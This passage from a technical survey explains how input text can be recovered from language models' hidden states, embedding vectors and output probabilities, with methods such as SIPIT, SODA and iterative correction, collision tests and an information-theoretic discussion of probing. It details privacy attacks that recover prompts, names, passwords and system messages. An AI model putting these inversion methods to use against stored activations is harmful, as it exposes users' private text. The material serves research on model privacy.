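| 1 | none | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | c |
| 2 | c | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | a |
| 3 | c a | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | b |

If the searcher tries the letters in alphabetical order and stops at each match, this takes six trials. The maximum is nine, three for each position. In general, the maximum is the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials.

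In this toy model, the last state alone would not identify the input, because "a c b" also ends in 4.5. SIPIT still succeeds because it only requires different next tokens to give different states after the same beginning, a weaker condition than the theorem's.

SIPIT also tolerates some noise. At the third position, the two candidates closest to each other are a at 3.5 and b at 4.5. If noise changes the observed value from 4.5 to 4.1, b is still the best match, but at 3.9 the searcher would choose a. The right token stays closest if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. SIPIT accepts a token if its state lies within a tolerance ε of the observed one, so ε must be at least as large as the noise but below that limit. The searcher doesn't know the limit in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when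 no token fits, or setting it using hidden states from known text.

Most of SIPIT's speed comes from the order in which it tries tokens. It treats the embedding of the unknown token as a vector that can take any value, and computes which direction to move this vector to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. After each move, it tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. A bad ordering makes the search slower but can't cause an error, because SIPIT checks each token by running the model.

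Nikolaou and colleagues mention an earlier attack by Thomas and colleagues (2025) that also worked token by token and used a language model to rank the candidates. It had no guarantee that only one token could match, so it had to score the whole vocabulary before choosing, whereas SIPIT can stop at the first match.

An attacker could get the hidden states of all positions from a leaked cache, for example, or from a setup where a phone runs a model's first layers and sends the results to a server that runs the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that stored hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the text itself.

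### Tests on real models

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of texts. For each model, they compared the last hidden states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in total. They tested models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, among others, and found no collision at any layer they examined. The smallest distances tended to grow with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

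The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. Unrelated texts never came comparably close, even when they led to the same next word. In one test, 10,000 different Wikipedia passages each preceded the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so the next word was always "dog". In Mistral 7B, the hidden states at the last token were at least 0.012 apart at the first layer and 3.49 apart at the last layer.

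Nikolaou and colleagues ran a second collision test on the ten prompts whose hidden states lay closest to others, where collisions seemed most likely. They added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, compared the results, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. This figure fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary produces about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but the same procedure gives only about 12.6 billion in total for GPT-2 Small, the other model in the test. This test is more relevant to SIPIT than the first because SIPIT has to tell apart different tokens after the same beginning.

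The recovery test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety of the prompts were meaningful sentences, and the rest were random tokens. All searches started from the hidden states at a single layer.

| Search method | Mean time per prompt | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 28 seconds | 100% |
| SIPIT with tokens in random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method adapted to the task | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

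SIPIT also recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens each: 50 from GPT-2's training data, 50 from Wikipedia and 50 random sequences. The random sequences took the least time, 107 seconds on average compared with 146 for the training data. SIPIT uses no information about which texts are likely, so its success can't come from a decoder prior.

Nikolaou and colleagues then tested SIPIT on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each model after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position. Llama took 549 seconds and Mistral 112, mainly because Llama's vocabulary is four times as large. Nikolaou and colleagues present the successful recovery as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. That follows only if the search compares the hidden states with those of the unrounded model, because running the same 4-bit model that produced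 them would introduce no noise.

### What happens when numbers are rounded

Nikolaou and colleagues presented *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. The main objection to the title's broad claim is that real models compute with rounded numbers.

For long prompts, counting shows that the objection is right. GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 numbers. Stored with 16 bits each, they can form at most 2^12,288 different vectors. But there are about 2^15,992 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 accepts, so some of them must share a last hidden state. The same is true for any length from 787 tokens up. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 numbers and a larger vocabulary, this becomes unavoidable at about 3,900 tokens, far below the 128,000 it accepts. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that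 any two real texts share a last hidden state. It also doesn't affect SIPIT, which has a vector for each token.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) identified prompts with nearly identical last hidden states more than a year before the injectivity theorem. The paper compares a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If information about position fades with distance, the two last hidden states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows.

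The reason is that an attention head outputs a weighted average of values. Suppose a head gives equal weight to a start marker with the value 0 and to each item in a row of ones. With 50 ones the average is 50/51, or 0.98039, and with 51 ones it is 51/52, or 0.98077. These numbers differ, as expected from the injectivity theorem. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, can only represent values about 0.004 apart in this range, so it rounds both to 0.98047.

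Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the digits in a row of 1s. Once the row had about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the last layer's state by an amount near the limit of machine precision. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied. In a similar test where the model had to copy the 1s, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

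The two theorems are compatible, because the distance between two hidden states can become as small as you like without being exactly zero. The collision tests don't contradict Barbero and colleagues' theorem, because the test inputs were mostly natural text and code, where such long repetitions are rare. The closest pairs in those tests resemble the theorem's cases, since they differ by a few extra line breaks at the end.

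Nikolaou and colleagues also used a strict criterion for a collision. Every pair of corresponding numbers had to agree to about one part in 100,000, while bfloat16 only distinguishes values that differ by roughly one part in 200. Von Strauss tested for collisions in bfloat16 more directly, running Llama 3 and Qwen models in that format on 100,000 texts and counting a collision whenever two stored vectors were identical bit for bit. No collisions occurred, even after von Strauss rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits there were some, mostly in the deeper layers.

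This is consistent with SIPIT's success on 4-bit models, whose weights were 4-bit but whose hidden states could still take many different values. Rounding the hidden states themselves merges vectors directly.

Von Strauss also reports that longer prompts are harder to tell apart by one measure, the distance between two hidden states divided by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the most similar 1% of pairs, this ratio fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Much of the fall may come from the division itself. Unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the distance is divided by almost 512 for the longest prompts and almost 16 for the shortest. The distance between nearest neighbours, adjusted for the overall size of the vectors, stayed fairly stable.

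For ordinary text at ordinary precision, last hidden states seem to be distinct, but this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem. They may not be distinct for long repetitive prompts. SIPIT avoids even Barbero and colleagues' problem, because it has one vector per position and the two sequences in their theorem have different lengths, so the number of vectors distinguishes them.

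### A search that sometimes fails

Even when only one input could have produced the hidden states, a search may not find it. Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) used the same information as SIPIT, the last layer's hidden states at all positions of GPT-2 Small, and their method also works from left to right. But while SIPIT tests a real token after every adjustment of the embedding, their method adjusts the embedding up to a thousand times or more before it tests the nearest tokens. If none of them reproduces the hidden state, it selects the nearest one.

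The 66.9% exact recovery of ten-token prompts mentioned earlier used 1,000 adjustments and up to 2,000 candidate tokens. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, exact recovery rose to 97.5%. The extra candidates mattered more than the extra adjustments, because in many of the failures the right token was close to the embedding the method had found, but not close enough to be among the candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the method may test a fifth of the vocabulary at each position.

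On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and took 0.65 seconds per token, while Słowikowski and Majewski's more accurate version recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds. Since SIPIT's full recovery shows that the hidden states contained enough information, the missing 4% reflect a weakness of the search.

The method most often failed on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, while it recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words have many others close by, so a small inaccuracy is enough to select the wrong one. Someone guessing from a knowledge of English would make the opposite errors, getting "of" right and the surname wrong. The search is more useful to an attacker than its exact-match rate suggests, because names and numbers are usually what an attacker wants.

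The method can also detect its own failures without the original text. After choosing a token, it runs the model and compares the resulting hidden state with the observed one. When the whole prompt was recovered correctly, the total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong choice, the error jumped and kept growing because every later position depended on the wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the error was about ten billion times larger in failed recoveries than in successful ones.

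### Search from the output alone

Someone who can see only a model's output has much less information. The model computes its next-token scores directly from the last position's hidden state, so finding the input from these scores is close to the problem that Nikolaou and colleagues left open. Their theorem concerns hidden states, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to output probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision.

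*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search called SODA for this case. It requires the model's weights, the output scores and the length of the input. SODA can't confirm the first token before looking for the second, so it adjusts all positions together. Each position starts as an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary. SODA runs the model on these blends, compares the scores with the observed ones, and shifts the blends to reduce the difference. After each step, it takes the strongest token at every position and checks whether the resulting prompt gives the observed scores. It also keeps pulling the blends back towards equality and occasionally restarts, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

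In the main test, Skapars and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and 10,000 sequences of one to ten random tokens. From the full scores for a single output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, against 19.7% for the best earlier method. But success depended heavily on length, and other models were harder:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
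|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The size of the model makes little difference by itself. GPT-2 XL has many times more parameters than GPT-2 Small but is about as easy to invert. Qwen is harder to invert, possibly because its vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

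Whenever SODA found an input that reproduced the scores, it was the original one. This fits the injectivity theorem and suggests that the failures on longer inputs come from the search rather than from a lack of information in the scores. SIPIT can check each token as it goes, whereas SODA gets an exact match only when all the tokens are right and has to rely on the gradient until then. When a search fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the input has a different length or SODA missed it.

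Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. For inputs of the same lengths, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories and 87.6% of Reddit comments. Adding a preference for fluent text raised these rates only slightly, to 98.1% and 88.7%, and lowered the rate for random tokens, so little of SODA's success comes from guessing what people are likely to write. With several restarts, it recovered natural inputs of up to 17 tokens.

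SODA recovers inputs much more reliably from the model's scores than from the text it produces. For inputs of at most three tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% of them from the full scores for one output token, and 91.8% from the 100 highest scores. With 100 tokens of output text and no scores, it recovered 16.7%. For inputs of one to ten tokens, it recovered 3.6% from 25 tokens of output text.

Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on 5,000 made-up messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal data. It recovered none of them completely, even with the full scores. It placed 139 private tokens correctly, including parts of passwords and ID card numbers, but these were less than 1% of all the private tokens.

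## How much text can a trained decoder recover from hidden states?

Search starts from scratch on every input and works poorly when given only one vector. An inverter does most of its computation during training.

The best decoders recover over 90% of 32-token passages exactly when given either the hidden states at all positions or a vector from a model built to summarise text. They have recovered between none and about a quarter of inputs from a single hidden state of an ordinary left-to-right model.

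### Building an inverter

The training data are pairs of a text *x* and its activation **h**, and the decoder learns to make the text as probable as possible given the activation. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, **h**),

and training adjusts the decoder's weights to lower the average over all pairs. Suppose the decoder gives the five tokens of "The lawyer questioned the judge" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of their product, about 8.1. If the decoder learns to read "judge" from the activation and raises its probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 5.8. Better guessing from "The lawyer questioned the" would lower it too, which is how the decoder prior gets in.

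This is the usual loss for a language model, with **h** as an extra input. The decoder works on sequences of vectors, so a small network first converts the activation into one. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) turn one vector into 16, which the decoder can attend to as if they were 16 tokens of a text to translate. Like many later researchers, they start from T5-base, which can already generate English, so training mainly has to teach it to use the vector.

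During training, the decoder always gets the correct previous tokens. When it recovers text, the previous tokens are ones it generated itself, so an early mistake can make the rest of the text wrong.

### Guess and correct

Morris and colleagues worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and many companies store the vectors in databases for search. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter for one such model, GTR-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, on 5 million Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. The inverter recovered most of the words but did not recover any passage exactly.

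They then added a second model to correct the first one's guesses:

1. The inverter writes a first guess.
2. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector.
3. The correction model takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

One passage described Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right year but gave the day as the 18th and the town as "Egeland". The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the passage exactly.

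With 50 rounds of correction, the method recovered 40.6% of passages exactly. The rate rose to 92.0% when Morris and colleagues kept several candidates in each round and continued with those whose vectors were closest to the target. The procedure is therefore partly a search, although it needs only the embedding model's output, not its weights. In a separate comparison, a correction model that received the guess's vector reached 52.0% after 50 rounds, while one without it reached 4.2%. The first guess made little difference, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds and starting from the inverter's guess gave 51.6%.

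Exact recovery fell sharply with length. For OpenAI's embedding model ada-002, the rate was 60.9% for web passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages of about 81. Recovery also fell on unfamiliar text. The GTR inverter, trained on Wikipedia, recovered only 26% of clinical notes exactly, although they were no longer than the Wikipedia passages. A later study, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), repeated the experiments and got similar scores after one correction, such as a BLEU score of 49.4 compared with 50.7 for Morris and colleagues.

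The method still works on newer embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied it to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections and a single candidate per round. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. They suggest the health-related instructions may have done best because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…". They didn't test what the decoder would write with no vector, so they can't say how much these patterns helped.

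### What each score misses

Exact match gives no credit for a near miss, so the third guess about Nabo Gass, which is missing a comma, scores the same as gibberish. Exact match also depends heavily on text length. A decoder that gets each token right 99.8% of the time, with independent errors, will reproduce 94% of 32-token texts perfectly but only 14% of 1,000-token texts.

Other scores give partial credit. Token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. Token F1 ignores order and combines the share of reconstructed tokens that appear in the original with the share of original tokens that appear in the reconstruction. BLEU measures overlap in runs of up to four words. The table scores three imperfect reconstructions of "The lawyer questioned the judge", ignoring capitalization. The last column is a simplified version of BLEU that counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

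| Reconstruction | Token accuracy | Token F1 | Word pairs found in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney questioned the judge | 80% | 80% | 2 of 4 |
| The judge questioned the lawyer | 60% | 100% | 3 of 4 |
| Yesterday the lawyer questioned the judge | 0% | 91% | 4 of 5 |

The first reconstruction is closest in meaning but has the lowest F1 and the fewest matching pairs. The second reverses who questioned whom but still has a perfect F1. In the third, an extra word at the start shifts all the later words out of position, so token accuracy is zero.

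Some researchers instead compare the two texts' embeddings. These similarity scores tend to be high for any reconstruction on the right topic. The second guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 even though it had the wrong day and the wrong town. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues left the measure out of *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) because nearly every method scores close to the maximum. Elaasar and Lopes report a score of 87.4 out of 100 on a related measure, BERTScore, for Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, though only 9.0% of the passages were recovered exactly.

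When particular details matter, it is better to count how many of them were recovered. Morris and colleagues recovered 26% of the clinical notes exactly but 89% of the full names in them, and the second figure is much more worrying for privacy.

### One hidden state or all of them

A hidden state in a left-to-right model mainly has to help predict what comes next, whereas an embedding model's vector is meant to represent the whole text. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested how much text a trained decoder can recover from one hidden state, taken halfway through the model's layers at the last token of a 32-token Wikipedia excerpt. The decoder had six layers and 57 million parameters and, like Morris and colleagues' inverter, received the state converted into 16 vectors.

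The inverter recovered no excerpt exactly. For GPT-2 Small, token accuracy was 5.5% after training on 100,000 pairs and 7.8%, or about two and a half tokens out of 32, after training on 500,000. For Mistral 7B, with 50,000 pairs and a slightly larger inverter, accuracy was 4.2%. Picking tokens at random would get almost none right, but as Bell notes of a similar result, the fair comparison is with what a decoder can guess from knowledge of the language alone. Writing "the" 32 times would get about 5% right.

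These results are weak evidence of what the hidden state contains. The Mistral inverter's training loss fell to zero, so it had memorised its 50,000 examples instead of learning a general rule. The GPT-2 inverter ended with a training loss of 1.73 per token, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 18%. Its token accuracy on new excerpts was much lower, perhaps because it had also partly memorised its examples, or because early mistakes moved later tokens out of position or led to more mistakes.

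GTR-base is a useful comparison because its vectors also have 768 numbers and the texts were also 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Its inverter also produced no exact matches in a single attempt, but correction raised the exact-match rate to 92%. Bell's inverter made only one attempt, was smaller than the one for GTR-base, and had at most a tenth as many training examples.

Given the hidden states at all 32 positions, almost the same decoder recovered 94% of GPT-2 excerpts exactly and got 99.8% of tokens right. Its design differed only in that it received each hidden state separately. This task is much easier because each token has its own vector, so the decoder can identify tokens more or less one by one instead of having to recover all 32 from a single vector.

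Inverters can also handle much longer texts this way. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, trained an encoder-decoder on hidden states from all positions and reached a token F1 of 81.6% for inputs of about 1,000 tokens. They needed only the hidden states for texts they chose, not access to the model's weights.

### Hidden states from output probabilities

Nazir and colleagues recover prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, but their method amounts to inverting hidden states. The probabilities determine the last layer's hidden state up to a linear map. To see why, take the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels, leaving

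ln(p_k / p_m) = u_k − u_m = (**w**_k − **w**_m) · **h**,

where **w**_k and **w**_m are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Each log ratio is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the model outputs probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, then ln(0.665/0.090) = 2 and ln(0.245/0.090) = 1, so the hidden state was (2, 1).

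Llama 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The log probability ratios of 4,096 tokens to one reference token give 4,096 equations, which are enough to solve for **h** if they are independent and the unembedding matrix is known. An attacker who doesn't know the matrix gets **h** multiplied by an unknown but fixed matrix. This multiplication loses no information, and the inverter can learn to handle it during training. Some tokens have nearly dependent rows in the unembedding matrix, so Nazir and colleagues use the ratios of 100 extra tokens.

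Nazir and colleagues trained T5-base on 2 million instructions to reconstruct prompts from these vectors. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, it recovered 24.3% of new instructions exactly from a single vector. That vector comes from the last position, so it is much like the one Bell tried to invert. The rate is probably higher because they had more data and a decoder already pretrained on English, and because instructions are more formulaic than Wikipedia excerpts. The chat model is also about to answer the instruction, so its last hidden state may need to encode more of the text than GPT-2's does in the middle of a sentence.

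Using more hidden states improved recovery. The model produces a new set of probabilities, and thus another hidden state, with each token of its answer. The exact-match rate rose to 40.5% with 16 hidden states and 47.0% with 32. The inverter trained on 32 reached 51.1% when Nazir and colleagues gave it 64. Each new hidden state can contain more information from the prompt, and the answer often repeats parts of the prompt or uses related words. In one case, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt once the model had written "fear".

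On unfamiliar prompts, the inverter exactly recovered 60.5% of programming requests, a higher rate than on text like its training data, but only 13.0% of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. System messages, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, were much harder to recover, with token F1 of 38% and 34% on two collections.

### Early and late layers

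Later layers are harder to invert, but results differ on how much harder. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) uses a classifier to identify the token at each position from its hidden state. Accuracy falls with depth but stays above 90% at every layer tested. The paper attributes the decline to growing overlap between the hidden states of different tokens, which form separate clusters in early layers. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) found deep layers so hard to invert that it uses two stages, the second of which is a trained text generator.

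Dong and colleagues compared layers most directly, though they used searches instead of a trained inverter. They tried to recover 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens from the hidden states at all positions of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The table gives the best exact-match rate at each layer.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6% |
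| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0% |

Much of this decline seems to come from the search method. At layer 8, their simpler method recovered 6.1% of the prompts, while the better one recovered 48.2% from the same hidden states. The simpler method adjusts the unknown embeddings directly, and by layer 8 its gradients reached about 10¹², far too large for stable adjustment. The better method builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and adjusts only their weights, which keeps the gradients under control. SIPIT recovers inputs exactly even from deep layers.

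Exact match can understate how much of a long text a method recovers. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the better method recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 86.9%, but it reproduced none of the longest prompts exactly.

### How much fits into a vector

Counting bits is one way to try to answer the question. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, so 32 arbitrary tokens take about 479 bits. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits, nearly 26 times as much.

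This shows that 32 tokens could fit, but not that they are stored or that a decoder can recover them. GTR-base's vectors and GPT-2 Small's hidden states each have 768 numbers, yet inverters recovered 92% of passages from GTR-base's vectors and none from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. Counting gives a definite answer only when a text is too long to fit, as with the longest prompts GPT-2 accepts. Most experiments that invert a single vector use far shorter texts.

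Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a vector can carry in practice. For each text, they put one vector in front of a language model's input, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector step by step until the model wrote out that text. They counted a length as a success if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right, given the correct tokens before each one.

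| Model | Numbers in the vector | Limit from counting bits | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 786 | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

The model can recover more book text than random words from the vector because it can predict part of the book text unaided. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measured how many fewer bits the model needed to predict the text with the vector than without it. For Pythia-160M, the reduction was 396 bits for books and 501 for random words. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for both.

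The Pythia figures show that the small model could use only about 400 to 500 of the 12,288 bits, roughly what 32 arbitrary tokens require. Ordinary prose of the same length needs fewer, probably under 200, given how well Pythia predicts it.

These figures estimate the most that a vector can convey to a particular model, and don't describe ordinary hidden states. Kuratov and colleagues adjusted each vector up to 5,000 times to reproduce one text, and supplied it as input in place of a token's embedding. A hidden state comes from processing a text once, in a model trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require storing the earlier text word for word.

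An inverter trained on examples needs similar activations to encode similar texts, but the optimized vectors also mostly lack this regularity. When Kuratov and colleagues started from different random values, they got very different vectors for the same text, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. In every case they examined, the reconstructed text contained errors at points along the straight line between two working vectors.

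## What does a successful reconstruction show about the information in a model?

Suppose a decoder recovers "The lawyer questioned the judge" from a hidden state. Someone might conclude that information about the sentence's subject is present in the hidden state, that this decoder can extract it, or that the model uses it. These claims need different evidence. The information is present if some decoder, however complicated, could work out the subject from the hidden state, and it is extractable by a particular decoder if that decoder can do so. The model uses the information if changing it in the hidden state would change the model's output.

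A successful reconstruction shows that a model's internal representations contain the text and that it can be extracted from them, provided the decoder didn't supply the text from its own prior. But if the model is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different representations, the representations are guaranteed to contain the text even if the model has learned nothing. Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the information.

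### Presence is almost automatic

Information theory measures presence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input text X and a hidden state **h**, it is

I(X; **h**) = H(X) − H(X | **h**).

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the text, in bits, before the hidden state is known, and H(X | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With eight equally likely prompts, H(X) is 3 bits. If each prompt has its own hidden state, anyone with a complete list of prompts and states can look up the prompt from its state. No uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 3 bits, which is as much information as the text has about itself. If two of the eight prompts shared a hidden state, one bit of uncertainty would remain a quarter of the time, and the mutual information would be 2.75 bits.

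Mutual information therefore depends on which inputs share a hidden state, not on how hard the decoding is. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last hidden states, and von Strauss extended the result to every layer. Ignoring rounding, the mutual information with the input is H(X) at every layer. Dong and colleagues' search recovered far fewer prompts from the last layer of Llama 2 7B than from an early one, but by this measure the two layers hold the same amount of information.

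The theorem also covers randomly initialized networks, so an untrained network holds as much information about its input as a trained one. Both contain the information about anything that follows from the text. If a prompt describes a chess position, the untrained network's hidden state contains the information about which side can force a win, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the position and work it out.

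### The same argument about classifier probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about classifier probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), five years before the injectivity theorem. They proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property such as part of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for words in two different sentences, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof covers only left-to-right models, so it doesn't prove their assumption about BERT.

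The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing something from a variable cannot add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences share vectors, one could also in principle compute the sentence from the vectors, so the two must hold the same amount. A perfect probe would then measure how much an English sentence reveals about its parts of speech, which is a fact about English and not about BERT.

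Pimentel and colleagues rejected the usual worry that a complex probe might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the representation, because the distinction doesn't affect mutual information. They recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. The uncertainty about the property minus the probe's average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate.

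Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed how far off such estimates can be. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's. In Basque, 0.36 bits remained with BERT's vectors and 0.29 with fastText's. Less uncertainty remained with BERT in only five of the eleven languages. Under their assumption, BERT's vectors determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors cannot hold less information than fastText's. Where BERT did worse, the probe must have missed some of the information in its vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they didn't define ease of extraction.

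Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but argued that a probe measures how well a chosen family of decoders can predict a property, and is not meant to estimate mutual information. They imagined a representation that assigns every sentence its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but they are useless without a table of all the sentences. BERT's vectors are more useful because BERT has already made the property easier to predict.

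### Usable information

A measure of this kind already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family of decoders V, for example all linear probes. Each decoder *f* takes the vector **h** and gives a probability to every possible value of the property Y. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best decoder in the family:

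H_V(Y | **h**) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*[**h**](Y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that don't receive **h**. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(**h** → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | **h**).

If V, the family of allowed decoders, contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which have as much mutual information with an enemy's plans as the decrypted text but are useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting them creates usable information, although the data-processing inequality rules out any gain in mutual information. In the same way, a model's layers can make a property easier to extract without adding any information about it.

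An example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a vector holds two independent random bits, *a* and *b*, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the vector determines it, so the mutual information between the vector and the label is one bit. A logistic probe computes a score *c* + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and converts it into the probability that the label is 1.

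| *a* | *b* | Label | Logistic probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *c* + *w*₁ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *c* + *w*₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *c* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ |

The probe should give high scores to the two middle rows and low scores to the top and bottom rows. But each pair of scores adds up to 2*c* + *w*₁ + *w*₂, so raising one total raises the other equally. The loss for a score *s* is log₂(1 + e^−s) when the label is 1 and log₂(1 + e^s) when it is 0. Both curves are convex, so under this constraint the average loss is smallest when all four scores are zero. The probe then always gives a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of one bit, the same as without the vector, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

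A probe can get most rows right and still have a higher average loss than guessing. With *c* = −0.5 and both weights equal to 1, the probe gets three of the four rows right, but its loss on the last row is so high that the average is 1.13 bits.

A two-layer network can extract the whole bit if its first layer computes *p* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) and *q* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and its second computes the score 20(*p* − 2*q* − 0.5). The score is 10 when the bits differ and −10 when they are equal. The average loss is about 0.00007 bits, and replacing 20 with a large enough number can make it arbitrarily small.

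If a model added a third number to the vector, equal to 1 when the bits differ, the logistic probe could extract the whole bit too. The mutual information would still be one bit.

A linear decoder can also recover both bits perfectly from the original vector. So one decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly even when an equally simple decoder can extract no information about some property of that input. For example, recovering "The lawyer questioned the judge" shows that the words can be extracted, but not that the model has computed who questioned whom.

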